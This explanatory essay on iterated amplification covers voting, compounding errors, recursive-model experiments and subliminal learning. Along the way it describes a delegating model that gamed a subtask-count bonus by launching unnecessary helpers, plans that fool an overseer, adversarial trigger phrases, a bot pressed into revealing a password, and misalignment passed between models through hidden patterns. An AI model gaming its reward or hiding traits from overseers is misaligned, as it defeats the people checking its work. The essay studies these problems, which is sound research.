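For a small failure rate $e$, the chance that exactly one of the three copies is bad is about $3e$. If the group chose at random, it would pick the bad suggestion a third of the time, and the overall failure rate would still be $e$. Voting helps only if the good copies recognise good suggestions more often than chance. If the bad suggestion wins in a share $q$ of these cases, the failure rate becomes about $3qe$, so $3q$ has the same role as $r$ did for shared failures. With ten subquestions, the bad suggestion can win at most one time in 30 if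 errors are not to grow with each round.

Christiano shows how it can be impossible for copies of a model to reduce their failure rate by voting. Suppose there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and the model picks among the hundred at random. If copies that have found different good answers can't agree with each other, a vote can't distinguish the bad answer from the rest or reduce the failure rate below 1%. Two transit plans, for example, can both be excellent and have nothing in common, so looking for answers that match won't identify them as good.

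Watts and Sokol (2026), in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, have the copies judge an answer instead of producing their own, which avoids matching. One model proposes an answer, several checkers vote on it, and the model tries again if too few approve. In one test, they pressed GPT-4o-mini to abandon its correct solution to a maths problem, and it gave a wrong answer in 62 of 100 attempts. Individual checkers approved 73% of good answers and 21% of bad ones. When at least four of six checkers had to approve, 15.6% of the accepted answers were wrong, and each accepted answer cost 6.6 times as much as an unchecked one. In a second test, a customer-service bot revealed a password in 11 of 50 responses (22%) without checkers and in 3.2% of accepted responses with them.

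Watts and Sokol prove that stricter voting can make failures as rare as desired if checkers approve some good answer more often than any bad one. They acknowledge that nobody can guarantee this when the number of possible answers is enormous. If the condition fails, stricter voting selects the bad answer that checkers approve most often, much as in Armstrong's story of the overseer who keeps asking for plans until one appeals.

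Christiano's scheme also needs the copies to have roughly equal abilities. If two ordinary people deliberate with a malicious superintelligence, it will probably get its way. Even if its own proposal loses the vote, it can steer the two people towards one of their own proposals that has a flaw they can't see.

Even without malice, discussion between unequal partners can make answers worse. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, gave one language model's worked solutions to another model before the second one solved the same 500 arithmetic problems. Solutions from Mistral corrected 32 of Llama 3.2's wrong answers and spoiled 114 of its right ones, so accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. In the other direction, Llama's solutions corrected 263 answers and spoiled only 10. If $p$ is the share of answers that are right before the exchange, $c$ the share of wrong answers it corrects and $\gamma$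 the share of right answers it spoils, the exchange helps only if

$$c > \frac{p}{1-p}\,\gamma.$$

At 75% accuracy, $c$ must be more than three times $\gamma$. The factor rises to 19 at 95% accuracy and 99 at 99%, so the more reliable the helpers already are, the less harm we can tolerate from a discussion between them.

Voting also needs a shared plan when a task involves a sequence of decisions. Three copies may each have a good plan for the tram network but propose different first moves. Whichever move wins, only the copy that proposed it has the rest of the plan. If that copy later fails, the other two can't take over, so the vote no longer protects against the failure. Christiano's solution is for the copies to agree on a version of the plan that any of them could continue. A version shared by only two copies would also work, provided the third can judge between them if they later disagree.

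### What voting costs in ability

Voting takes time that the copies could have spent on the problem, because they have to discuss and criticise each other's suggestions. Christiano therefore treats the two kinds of amplification as opposites. Splitting a question adds an amount $\Delta'$ of ability and multiplies the failure rate by $R'$. Voting removes an amount $\Delta$ of ability and divides the failure rate by $R$. A designer can gain both ability and reliability if

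$$\frac{\Delta'}{\log R'} > \frac{\Delta}{\log R}.$$

A split multiplies the failure rate by $R'$, and a vote divides it by $R$, so keeping the rate constant takes $\log R'/\log R$ votes per split. The system improves only if those votes remove less ability than the split adds. With ten subquestions, $R'$ is about 10, and for helpers that fail 1% of the time, a vote of three gives an $R$ of about 34. A vote could then remove up to 1.5 times as much ability as a split adds and the system would still improve.

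The condition is easiest to meet when the starting model is very reliable, because a vote that squares the failure rate reduces it by a larger factor when the rate is lower. Designers could then hold votes less often. If they held one only every third round, for instance, the failure rate would have to be below about 1 in 3,000 before each vote. But if the copies are only moderately good at recognising bad suggestions, each vote divides the failure rate by the same constant, and this advantage disappears. Christiano thought it quite plausible, but not certain, that suitable methods exist. He also warned that without reliability amplification, cascading failures could be fatal to the attempt to build a powerful aligned agent out of weak ones.

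The problem is less severe in the reward version of amplification. A model that imitates an overseer who fails 1% of the time learns to fail 1% of the time. If the overseer instead gives scores between 0 and 1, random failures at that rate change a plan's average score by at most 0.01. A harmful plan that deserves 0 might average 0.01, and a good plan that deserves 1 might average 0.99, so training still strongly favours the good plan. Even after ten calls without voting, when the overseer fails 9.6% of the time, the two plans' average scores would be about 0.1 and 0.9.

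Christiano adds that reinforcement learning may not be precise enough to remove every bad decision, and amplification would multiply any that remain. The argument also covers only random failures. If one kind of plan always fools the overseer, it receives full reward every time, and reinforcement learning will find it more readily than imitation would.

### A million moves without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that voting can work over very long tasks. Its system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the solution takes $2^{20} - 1 = 1{,}048{,}575$ moves. MAKER used separate calls to gpt-4.1-mini, a small language model, for each move.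 Each call received the strategy, the previous move and the current positions of the disks, and returned the next move and the new positions.

The model made an error in roughly one normal-length response in 1,000, so a single run of the whole task would have contained about 1,000 errors. For each move, MAKER kept sampling until one answer was $m$ votes ahead of every other. If there is only one wrong alternative, the right answer wins with probability

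$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{e}{1-e}\right)^m}.$$

At this error rate, MAKER would complete the whole task about a third of the time if it required a lead of two votes, and 99.9% of the time if it required a lead of three. Meyerson and colleagues chose three, and MAKER got every move right. The required lead grows very slowly with the number of moves. By the same formula, a task of a trillion moves would need a lead of five.

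MAKER also discarded any response that was longer than 750 tokens (a token is a short piece of text) or had the wrong format, on the theory that responses tend to get longer when a model's reasoning goes wrong. The error rate rose to around 10% in responses longer than about 700 tokens. These were too rare to affect the average much, but discarding long or badly formatted responses clearly reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong, so it lowered $r$ more than $e$.

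Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues tested the model twice on 10,000 random moves and found none that it got wrong both times. This is modest evidence that the errors are independent, because if each test contained about ten errors, an $r$ of 10% would still produce no overlap roughly a third of the time. The full run is stronger evidence, because about 1,000 first votes should have been wrong and the voting corrected all of them.

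One move took 18 votes to decide. Several responses read the list of disks on a peg backwards, mistook disk 14, at the bottom, for the top disk, and moved disk 13 onto it. In the published samples, the wrong answers agree on this move but list the resulting positions differently, so MAKER counted them as separate answers. This helped the right answer, because it only had to stay ahead of each wrong answer individually. Meyerson and colleagues found no apparent reason why a few moves had much higher error rates than others, and they warn that a single such step can make a long task fail.

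The task suited voting unusually well because every move has a single correct result. MAKER could therefore compare answers directly and never faced Christiano's 99 good answers. Each call needed only the positions of the disks, so the calls never had to agree on a plan. The researchers also supplied the strategy and knew the correct answer to every step, which let them measure the error rate before deciding how large a lead to require. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish execution like this from insight, such as devising a strategy, which may involve uncertainty that no amount of voting removes. Most of the work on a transit plan is closer to insight.

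A smaller experiment came nearer to amplification. The model recursively split multiplication problems into simpler ones, using votes to choose how to split them, which answers to accept for the smallest pieces, and how to combine the results. With enough votes, it solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. These steps, too, have answers that anyone can check.

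MAKER also relied on small steps, whereas distillation makes each call do more work with every round. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the computation needed for reliable voting grows exponentially with the number of moves per call, because two samples have to match on every move. At 99% accuracy per move, a call that makes 100 moves gets them all right only 37% of the time. A distilled model returns only its final answer, so its samples match more easily. But if $A_5$ does the work of thousands of nodes in one call, voting can correct errors at only one point, whereas MAKER could have corrected them at thousands.

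## What experiments with trained models at the nodes have shown

The error recurrence depends on how often distillation spoils an answer and how much of the overseer's unreliability the next model copies. Neither can be calculated from the recurrence itself, and few experiments bear on either. The 2018 tests by Christiano and colleagues still come closest to the scheme as designed, but they used networks that were tiny by current standards, and their tasks were puzzles with known answers.

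### Five puzzles and a hard-coded overseer

In each task, the network $X$ answers questions about a large set of facts. The algorithm that replaces $H$ can look up individual facts itself.

| Task | Question | How the algorithm splits it | Queries to the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an element end up after up to 63 applications? | Halves the number of applications | 7,000 |
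| Expression evaluation | What is the value of $x$, given a list of definitions such as $x := f(y, z)$? | Looks up the definition, then asks for $y$ and $z$ | 6,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group that contains $x$? | Asks for a point on the way to the labelled one, then for that point's label | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from $x$ to $y$ along one-way links? | Asks for the first step, then for the distance from there | 24,000 |
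| Wildcard search | What do the values of $f$ add up to, over all binary strings that fit a pattern with gaps? | Fills the first gap with 0, then with 1, and adds the results | 10,000 |

Ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of correctly labelled examples to learn the same tasks. This comparison slightly overstates amplification's advantage, because $X$ also trained on a great many examples. But the system produced those examples itself, and only the human predictor $H'$ needed data from outside.

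Amplification took about twice as much computation per question as supervised learning. To produce each training answer, the system calls $X$ and $H'$ between 3 and 10 times each. $X$ then trains on that answer about 10 times before the system discards it, so producing an answer takes about as much computation as training on it. Christiano and colleagues produced the answers in parallel on a second machine, so training took no more wall-clock time than supervised learning.

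They also tracked accuracy on the permutation task separately for each depth, which is the number of levels of splitting that a question needs. At depth 1 the algorithm can square or cube the permutation with look-ups alone. Two patterns held throughout training. $X$ was always less accurate than the amplified system at the same depth, because it was learning to imitate that system. And the amplified system at depth $j+1$ was slightly less accurate than $X$ at depth $j$, because it needed $X$ to get several depth-$j$ questions right. So accuracy fell at every step of the sequence

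$$\text{Amplify}_j \;\to\; X_j \;\to\; \text{Amplify}_{j+1} \;\to\; X_{j+1}.$$

The first and third steps are the distillation error, and the middle one is the compounding that the recurrence describes.

$X$ learned these tasks effectively, so its distillation error must have become small. The hardest permutation questions have depth 5, and an answer from $X$ at that depth depends on $1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31$ learned answers. If all 31 must be right and errors are independent, 90% accuracy at depth 5 requires a distillation error of at most 0.34% per answer.

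The set-up helps to explain this. The look-ups were always correct, so no error could enter at the bottom of the tree, and the algorithm combined subanswers without error. The system also discarded each training answer after about ten uses, so answers that an early, inaccurate $X$ had helped to produce soon dropped out of training. Unlike in a sequence of separate frozen models, where a mistake in $A_2$ stays in $A_2$, the low-depth answers kept improving, and so did the answers built on them.

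### What kept the training stable

Besides answering subquestions with averaged past weights, Christiano and colleagues used a curriculum. Training began with puzzles of size 8, and the maximum size rose a step whenever $X$ reached 85% accuracy, up to 64. Each increase temporarily lowered accuracy on the hardest puzzles. At any time, about half of the puzzles were the current maximum size and the rest were mostly smaller, so $X$ kept training on sizes it had already learned. Supervised learning also needed the curriculum.

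The 85% figure measured how often $X$ predicted the amplified system's answer, whether or not that answer was right. The curriculum could therefore run without knowing the correct answers, but a system with a consistent error could have passed every stage. The researchers could rule this out only because they were able to compute the true answers for the final evaluation.

Some of the algorithms also included checks. In the shortest-path task, the algorithm queries $X$ for the first step from $x$ towards $y$. It gets a second candidate by querying $X$ again or picking a random neighbour of $x$, then looks up whether each candidate is a neighbour of $x$. If both are, it queries $X$ for which one is closer to the target. Even when $X$ has learned nothing, the procedure still returns a legal step, and small improvements in $X$ lead to slightly better steps. When subanswers contradict each other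 or don't determine an answer, the algorithm can return a question mark instead of a guess.

The tests show that the loop can converge without correct labels when the splitting rule is right and the facts at the lowest level are reliable. Christiano and colleagues say the tests don't show whether people can split interesting real tasks, or whether a network could learn the messy way people would split them.

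### A model more reliable than its overseer

The algorithm in those tests never failed at random, as a tired person might. Richard Möhn's *Announcing the Farlamp project* describes a plan, funded by Christiano, to add such failures and find out when amplification raises or lowers the failure rate, and whether designers always need a separate step, such as voting, to keep it low.

In 2020 he reported his first experiments in *Training a tiny SupAmp model on easy tasks*, where "SupAmp" is his name for the 2018 system. One result he found encouraging was that the model learned to be more reliable than the amplified system overseeing it.

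This is compatible with the 2018 finding that $X$ is always less accurate than its overseer, because distillation can average out scattered errors, as *Transcendence* showed. Suppose a faulty overseer gives the right element of a 64-element permutation with probability $1-e$ and otherwise picks one of the other 63 at random. A network that learns to predict these answers does best, on average, by matching their frequencies, so it gives the right element a probability of $1-e$ and each wrong one $e/63$. With $e = 10\%$, these probabilities are 90% and about 0.16%. If the network outputs its most probable answer, it is always right, even though its overseer is wrong 10% of the time.

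With unlimited data, this works as long as

$$1 - e > \frac{e}{63},$$

which holds for any failure rate below 98%. If the overseer's failures always produced the same wrong element, the limit would be 50%. And a network that samples from its probabilities, instead of taking the most probable answer, fails exactly as often as the overseer.

In practice a network rarely sees the same permutation twice, so it has to average across similar questions. The halving rule explains most of the training answers but not the random ones, which follow no rule. A network could still memorise the faults if it trained on the same examples for long enough.

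So distillation can remove random faults while adding errors of its own, and which effect is larger depends on the overseer. In 2018 there were no random faults to remove. If distillation removes a share $s$ of the failures, the failure rate $e_n$ follows roughly

$$e_{n+1} \approx d + (1-s)\,k\,e_n$$

while it is small, where $d$ is the distillation error and $k$ the number of subquestions. With ten subquestions, failures stop multiplying only if distillation removes more than 90% of them.

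Möhn's result is weak evidence that real training does this. He warned that small models and easy tasks yield few insights. His other results either confirmed his understanding of the code or were useless because of his mistakes. He had planned to repeat the tests with the reward version of amplification, but left alignment research in 2020.

### Summaries of summaries

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) tried a related scheme on summarising whole novels, a task without an answer key. They cut each book into about 200 passages of roughly 600 tokens. A version of GPT-3 summarised each passage, then summarised those summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and repeated this until one summary remained, usually three levels above the text. They used the same network at every level.

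People first wrote summaries for the network to imitate. They then compared pairs of its summaries, and a second network learned to predict which ones they preferred. Reinforcement learning then trained the first network to write summaries that the second scored highly. Wu and colleagues describe this as a form of iterated amplification in which a fixed rule splits the task. Splitting the task saved labellers a lot of time, because reading a full book took more than 12 hours, over 50 times as long as doing one of the smaller tasks.

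For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote summaries, and rated the model's summaries from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6, and over 15% received a 5. A few were as good as the human summaries, but on average they were much worse.

Ratings for whole books were also clearly lower than ratings for any of the separate steps, which Wu and colleagues attributed to errors accumulating from level to level. In one of their examples, from *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for a character's hand, and the chapter makes it clear that he wants a dance. The model saw only a short passage and wrote that he had proposed marriage.

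The rating rule made such an error hard to remove. Labellers judged each summary only against the text the model had received, which above the lowest level consisted of other summaries, so one level up, a sentence about the marriage proposal would count as accurate. Wu and colleagues would have preferred to let labellers consult the original book and use the lower summaries only as an aid, but their models could read too little text at once, and the change would have complicated the software and the labellers' work.

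Some failures occurred without any node making a mistake. A novel may build up resentment between two characters through dozens of small details, each too minor for a chapter summary, so the final summary can miss the main theme. The recurrence for errors doesn't cover this case, and neither voting nor more accurate helpers would fix it. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency.

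Poor summaries also made the training signal noisier at the higher levels, because labellers agreed with each other less when the summaries they worked from were less coherent. Each round of training changed the network's summaries, so the higher levels always received inputs unlike those they had trained on. This wasn't always harmful, since further training on the passages generally improved the summaries one level up.

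Training on the whole tree brought no clear benefit over training on the first group of passages and their joint summary. Among the largest models, the last one trained on the whole tree was worse at every level than its predecessor. Wu and colleagues had no good explanation and couldn't rule out a bug. They did find that repeated training had left one model strongly favouring summaries that began with a character's name and the word "reflects". To avoid carrying such habits forward, they started each new run of reinforcement learning from the latest model trained on human-written summaries instead of from the best model so far.

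The researchers kept the tree in this system rather than distilling it into one network that reads a book and returns a summary, so an overseer could trace a doubtful claim down to the passage it came from. This doesn't always work, because a node can draw on knowledge from outside its input. When the researchers gave many characters in a Harry Potter book new names, the model still changed "you-know-who" to Voldemort, a name that the altered text did not use for him.

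GPT-3, the model used in the experiment, could read 2,048 tokens at a time, while the 200 passages of a typical book total about 120,000. GPT-5, released in 2025, can read 272,000 tokens at a time, enough for the whole book.

### Language models that call themselves

Splitting a long text is still useful even when it fits in a model's context window, because models become less reliable as the text grows. Zhang and colleagues built a system that stores the text in a programming environment instead of feeding it directly to the model. The model writes code that splits the text, sends pieces to further model calls and combines the results. On a task that involves comparing pairs of entries in a long list, GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 alone and 58 with one level of calls to the smaller GPT-5-mini.

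Zhang and colleagues also varied how deeply calls could nest. At depth 0, the model can write code but can't call another model. At depth 1, it can call an ordinary model, and at greater depths the models it calls can call others.

| Maximum depth | GPT-5, comparing pairs | Qwen3-Coder, labelling and counting entries | Qwen3-Coder, searching 1,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.9 | 43.5 | 46.0 |
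| 1 | 58.0 | 48.0 | 44.7 |
| 2 | 65.5 | 26.0 | 68.0 |
| 3 | 76.0 | 32.0 | 68.7 |

GPT-5 improved with every level on the first task. Qwen3-Coder, a large open model, got much worse at labelling beyond depth 1. Zhang and colleagues explain that it often makes syntax errors that ruin its output, and that with nested calls the helpers make them too. This fits the recurrence, in which each extra level does more harm when the model is unreliable. But the same model got much better at searching documents, and its average over four tasks fell only from about 43 at depth 1 to 41.5 at depth 3. The pairs task has just 20 questions and the labelling task 50, so small differences mean little.

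Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, repeated the tests with two other open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. One level of calls helped on complex tasks, but a second level lowered accuracy. Calls also lowered accuracy on simple look-up tasks, and running times could rise from 3.6 to 344.5 seconds.

None of these models had been trained for the job. After the small Qwen3-8B learned from a larger model's transcripts, its scores on four unrelated tasks rose by a median of 28%, and it ran more than three times as fast. Zhang and colleagues trained it only on the top-level model's moves, reasoning that answering a subquestion takes little more than general reasoning ability. In iterated amplification terms, Qwen3-8B learned the job of $H'$, which is to split questions and combine the answers. It did not learn to give the combined answer in one step, which $X$ learned to do in 2018.

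Gandhi and colleagues trained every copy in the tree, using only crafting puzzles of medium difficulty. The resulting model solved 88% of hard puzzles, compared with 20% for a model trained without delegation, even though both had enough room to read everything. On 50 research questions that required web searches, delegation raised the success rate from 24% to 40%, but took about 18 times as long on the questions that both models solved. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) notes that Gandhi and colleagues did not study what leads to this generalisation.

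Success depended heavily on how the copies were rewarded. In a shorter test on the puzzles, the success rate was 89% when each copy was rewarded for its own subtask and 79% when every copy was rewarded for the result of the whole task. In another test, the parent received a bonus for the number of subtasks its helpers completed. It learned to launch many copies on easy, unnecessary subtasks, and the success rate collapsed after about 40 training steps. Basing the bonus on the share of subtasks completed, rather than the number, prevented this. A transcript from the failed run would have shown a long list of correctly solved subquestions, so an overseer who checks only the subanswers could miss this kind of failure.

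Training all copies at once also means the helpers change while the parent learns to use them. In Kimi K2.5, another system Gandhi and colleagues describe, only the top-level model is trained, and the helpers stay fixed at an older version. Christiano similarly suggested letting an older model assist the grader, but in Kimi K2.5 the older model does the subtasks.

A parent in such a tree may know very little about how its helpers work. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes a design in which each copy reads only the text of its own subproblem and returns only the answer, so the parent has the same difficulty that $H$ had with $A_3$.

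*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* trains one network to split tasks, solve them and grade its own copies. Before a copy starts on a subtask, its parent writes a weighted list of success criteria, which is then fixed. The same network scores the copy's work against the list, and that score becomes the copy's reward.

There is an obvious danger in this arrangement. If task reward also trained the criteria, the grader and the solver could drift together, with scores rising and the work getting no better. The researchers therefore ran several attempts at the same subtask and had a program or an outside language model mark each as a success or a failure. They rewarded the network for writing criteria that ranked the successes above the failures. On a set of text games that require coordination, the results were:

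| Training method | Games solved |
|---|---|
| Gandhi and colleagues' method, with an outside judge scoring subtasks | 51.9% |
| Self-grading, with no training of the criteria | 51.1% |
| Self-grading, with criteria trained on outside judgements | 60.3% |
| The same, plus a reward for useful splitting | 65.1% |

Self-grading without outside judgements was about as good as using the judge throughout. But almost all the improvement came after the researchers tied the criteria to outside judgements, and the full method needed about a quarter as many outside judgements as Gandhi and colleagues' method. On the crafting puzzles, the researchers also tried rewarding criteria for spreading the scores of different attempts further apart. Success fell from 74.8% to 65.8%, probably because a list of criteria can give attempts very different scores and still rank them in the wrong order.

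These experiments used a single model with four billion parameters and two artificial benchmarks, and the games had a definite outcome for the whole task. The researchers acknowledge that a network could still learn to exploit its own criteria, and they have not yet studied tasks whose final result nobody can verify exactly, which they leave to future work.

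## Defects that every copy of a model shares

A training loop can average out scattered mistakes, as Möhn's tests suggested, but not a mistake that a model makes every time. Suppose that copy $i$ of $A_1$ answers a question about cost with the true figure plus $b + \varepsilon_i$. The first part, $b$, is the same for every copy, while $\varepsilon_i$ varies at random around zero with variance $\sigma^2$. If $H$ averages $N$ copies, the expected squared error is

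$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{N}.$$

Using more copies reduces only the noise in the answers, not the error $b$ that every copy shares. Distillation also removes the noise but keeps $b$, because a network trained to minimise squared error learns the average answer to each question, which is the true figure plus $b$. Training even discourages a correction, since a network that gave the true figure would match its training answers less well than one that repeated the error.

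The defect is also harder to notice, because when three copies all give the same wrong figure, their agreement looks like confirmation. Different figures would give $H$ a reason to look more closely.

### A metro that looks too cheap

Suppose a city is choosing between a tram and a metro. In round one, nearly all the questions $H$ answers are about lines above ground, and $A_1$ learns to assume that tunnels cost about as much to maintain. Its estimates for tunnels are always 30% too low, and its other estimates are correct.

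| Cost over 30 years, in millions | Tram | Metro, true cost | Metro, according to $A_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 500 | 640 | 640 |
| Maintenance | 400 | 400 | 280 |
| Land | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,100 | 980 |

In round two, $H$ asks $A_1$ for the metro's three costs and adds them up. Asking each question three times doesn't help, because every copy of $A_1$ gives 280 million for maintenance. $A_2$ learns to give a total of 980 million, which is only 11% too low because the other two costs are correct. But $A_2$ also has to learn to answer questions about tunnel maintenance alone. $H$ works these out by asking $A_1$ for the cost per kilometre and multiplying it by the length of the tunnel. $A_1$ gives 28 million instead of 40 million, so the result for ten kilometres is also 30% too low.

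In round three, $H$ asks $A_2$ for both totals and compares them. The metro costs 100 million more than the tram, but $A_2$'s totals make it look 20 million cheaper, so $A_3$ learns to recommend the metro. An error that had shrunk to 11% of the total now causes a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question, and every copy of $A_3$ will give that answer.

The defect also changes what $H$ asks. Suppose $H$ examines in detail only costs above 300 million. $H$ then examines the tram's maintenance but not the metro's, which appears to cost less than that. As a result, $H$ never asks about pumps, ventilation or fire safety, the questions most likely to expose the mistake. The human predictor $H'$ trains on these transcripts and learns to skip the same questions. If the designers then choose training questions based on what $H'$ asks, later models will get even less practice with tunnels than $A_1$ did.

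### Questions missing from the training set

The choice of training questions affects which topics a model has seen and, as Christiano and colleagues point out, how the network divides its limited capacity among them. Their permutation task shows how much care this choice takes even when the designers know every possible subquestion. A question about applying a permutation 63 times leads to one about applying it 31 times, then 15, 7 and 3, so errors at small exponents affect the answers for nearly all larger ones.

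The researchers first picked one of five ranges of exponents (2–3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31 or 32–63), each equally likely, and then an exponent within it, so each range got 20% of the questions. If they had picked exponents from 2 to 63 with equal probability, only 3% of questions would have had exponents of 2 or 3, and about 52% would have had exponents of 32 or more.

Nobody can list in advance every kind of question that planning a transit system will raise. The breakdown that Christiano and colleagues sketch soon reaches interest rates on public debt, returns on other uses of the money, and effects on the landscape. A model trained mainly on transport might misjudge interest rates, and the same error would then affect every comparison of immediate and future costs.

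The problem is most serious in situations that are rare in training. A commenter on *Prize for probable problems* objected that alignment depends heavily on what a system does in extreme situations, which are hard to test, so even the first round might fail to preserve alignment. Someone replied that a model will fall back on habits from ordinary cases, and that whether the model remains corrigible matters more. They thought suitable training could probably prevent catastrophic failures in extreme situations, but they weren't very confident.

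### Inputs on which every copy fails

Some defects appear only on particular inputs. Suppose every copy of a model estimates a tunnel's maintenance cost at zero whenever a document describes the lining as "self-renewing". A million ordinary test questions might never include that phrase, but a contractor who discovered its effect could put it in every bid.

Christiano's proposed remedy, security amplification, aims to make such inputs harder to find. He measures security by how hard it is to find a bad input rather than by how often one turns up at random, because someone may be searching for one. He wants each round to multiply the difficulty. If finding a bad input takes one day at first and each round doubles the time, the search takes nearly three years after ten rounds, compared with 11 days if each round only adds a day. Like voting, the method needs a reasonably good starting model,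 and it can't fix one that fails on common inputs.

Christiano hoped the low-bandwidth version of amplification would achieve this. One copy might see a single word of the bid and answer questions about its meaning, while others worked with descriptions such as "a claim that this object has that property". The copies would also vary their wording at random. The contractor could then no longer trigger the failure just by writing the phrase, and would have to get the system to produce it internally despite the random wording.

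A misleading argument is harder to deal with, because somebody has to judge it eventually. Christiano suggested that $H$ look at a summary of the steps that made the argument convincing and ask whether they justify the conclusion. If the trick is inside a single step, another round can split that step. But a bad argument might remain convincing at every level of summary, and then more rounds could not make an attack harder than finding that argument. Christiano had trouble imagining a plausible example, and he wasn't sure that an argument that survived so much scrutiny should count as an attack.

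The objections from Langlois and Saunders are a more direct threat, because they imply that splitting an input may not make attacks any harder to carry out and may make them harder to notice. In the discussion of the prize, Christiano says he had already lowered his overall goals for security amplification because of another critic's comment. He has since added that splitting the input can't work on its own, although he still considers the basic approach plausible.

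Even if security amplification works, it removes only weaknesses that the model inherited from $H$. Weaknesses that come from the training process remain. The metro defect is one of these, since $A_1$, not $H$, applied surface costs to tunnels. Christiano also expects it to be hard to tell whether a round has improved security.

### Traits that pass through unrelated answers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that removing every training answer that shows a known defect may not be enough to stop it. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes how Cloud's team told a language model that it loved owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed any output that referred to the trait, then trained another copy of the same model on the rest. The copy chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Misaligned models also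 passed on their misalignment through numbers, even after the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations. Cloud and colleagues call this subliminal learning.

Ordinary prose can have the same effect. Gisler and colleagues had a model that preferred dolphins paraphrase 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals, and kept only the paraphrases that a second model rated as faithful. A student model trained on them preferred dolphins 19 percentage points more often than one trained on a neutral model's paraphrases. When the original sentences were insulting to dolphins, the difference was still 18 points. The effect varied a lot between animals, and for owls it was not statistically significant.

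The traits can be more complicated than a favourite animal. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters, then trained a student on the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8%, compared with 95.2% for the teacher. In another test, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. A student that learned only from the teacher's predictions for number sequences answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none with male names. A defect that appears only in answers about tunnels could presumably spread in the same way, through answers about an unrelated subject such as bus timetables.

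These results depend heavily on the teacher and student having started as the same network, and a short derivation shows why. Let the starting weights be $\theta_0$ and the teacher's weights $\theta_0 + \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is small. On any given question, the teacher's output differs from the original network's by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ describes how sensitive the output is to each weight. A student that starts at $\theta_0$ and takes one small training step towards the teacher's output changes its weights in the direction $J^\top J\Delta$. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

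$$\Delta^\top J^\top J \Delta = |J\Delta|^2 \geq 0.$$

So the student moves towards the teacher or sideways, but never away, whatever the question is about. A student with different starting weights has a different $J$, so the overlap can be negative and the student can move away from the teacher.

This covers only one small step, but Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested it over a whole training run in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. Their teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits. The student started with the same weights and learned only to imitate, on images of random noise, three of the teacher's outputs that didn't stand for any digit. It then recognised 55% of real digits on average, against 10% for guessing. Each step pulled the student only very slightly towards recognising digits. When the researchers removed that pull, the student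 imitated the three outputs just as well but recognised only 10% of digits.

A shared start is not strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used Pythia, a family of small language models. They gave teachers a favourite animal, trained students on number sequences from those teachers, and compared each student with control students that had learned from a teacher without the preference.

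| What teacher and student have in common | Share of runs in which the student exceeded every control | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the pretraining data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) also found much weaker transfer between different models. Its proposed defence limits how far the student's internal activations can move in the direction of the trait, but designers must already know that direction.

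Studies differ on how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it depends on LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on instead of all the network's weights. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained every weight. It also largely disappeared when the student received different general instructions in testing than in training. Tang and colleagues did find transfer when training all the weights, though in a much smaller model. So training every weight doesn't reliably prevent the effect, but results from one set-up may not carry over to another.

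Models in iterated amplification usually share a starting point, either because each begins with its predecessor's weights, because designers train one network continuously, or because every model starts from the same pretrained network. In the first two cases, the new model already has the defect before the round begins. The defect will remain unless the training answers remove it, and answers from a model with the same defect probably won't. If designers start again from an earlier network, the defect has to be passed on through the training data, and some of it may be lost.

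The experiments also differ from amplification in that the students learned directly from the teacher's output, while in amplification $H$ or $H'$ writes the final answer. A person who rewrites the subanswers could disrupt the hidden pattern, but an $H'$ that mostly copies them might not.

### Following a trait through ten models

Measuring a single round can't show whether small effects accumulate over later rounds. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) weakened two models' tendency to refuse harmful requests, then trained student models only on the weakened models' answers to harmless requests. The students could acquire a substantial part of the weakness, but König and colleagues left open whether further rounds would add to it.

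Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, tracked a preference for owls through ten generations of models. Only the original teacher trained on text about owls. Each later model started as a fresh copy of the same base model and trained on number sequences from its predecessor. When asked to choose an animal, the original teacher always mentioned owls. The share of answers mentioning owls fell to 55.6% in the first generation and 21.1% in the tenth, compared with zero for the untreated base model. These rates may not be typical, because Vo and colleagues selected two of the three chains for having teachers with unusually many sequences that passed the filter.

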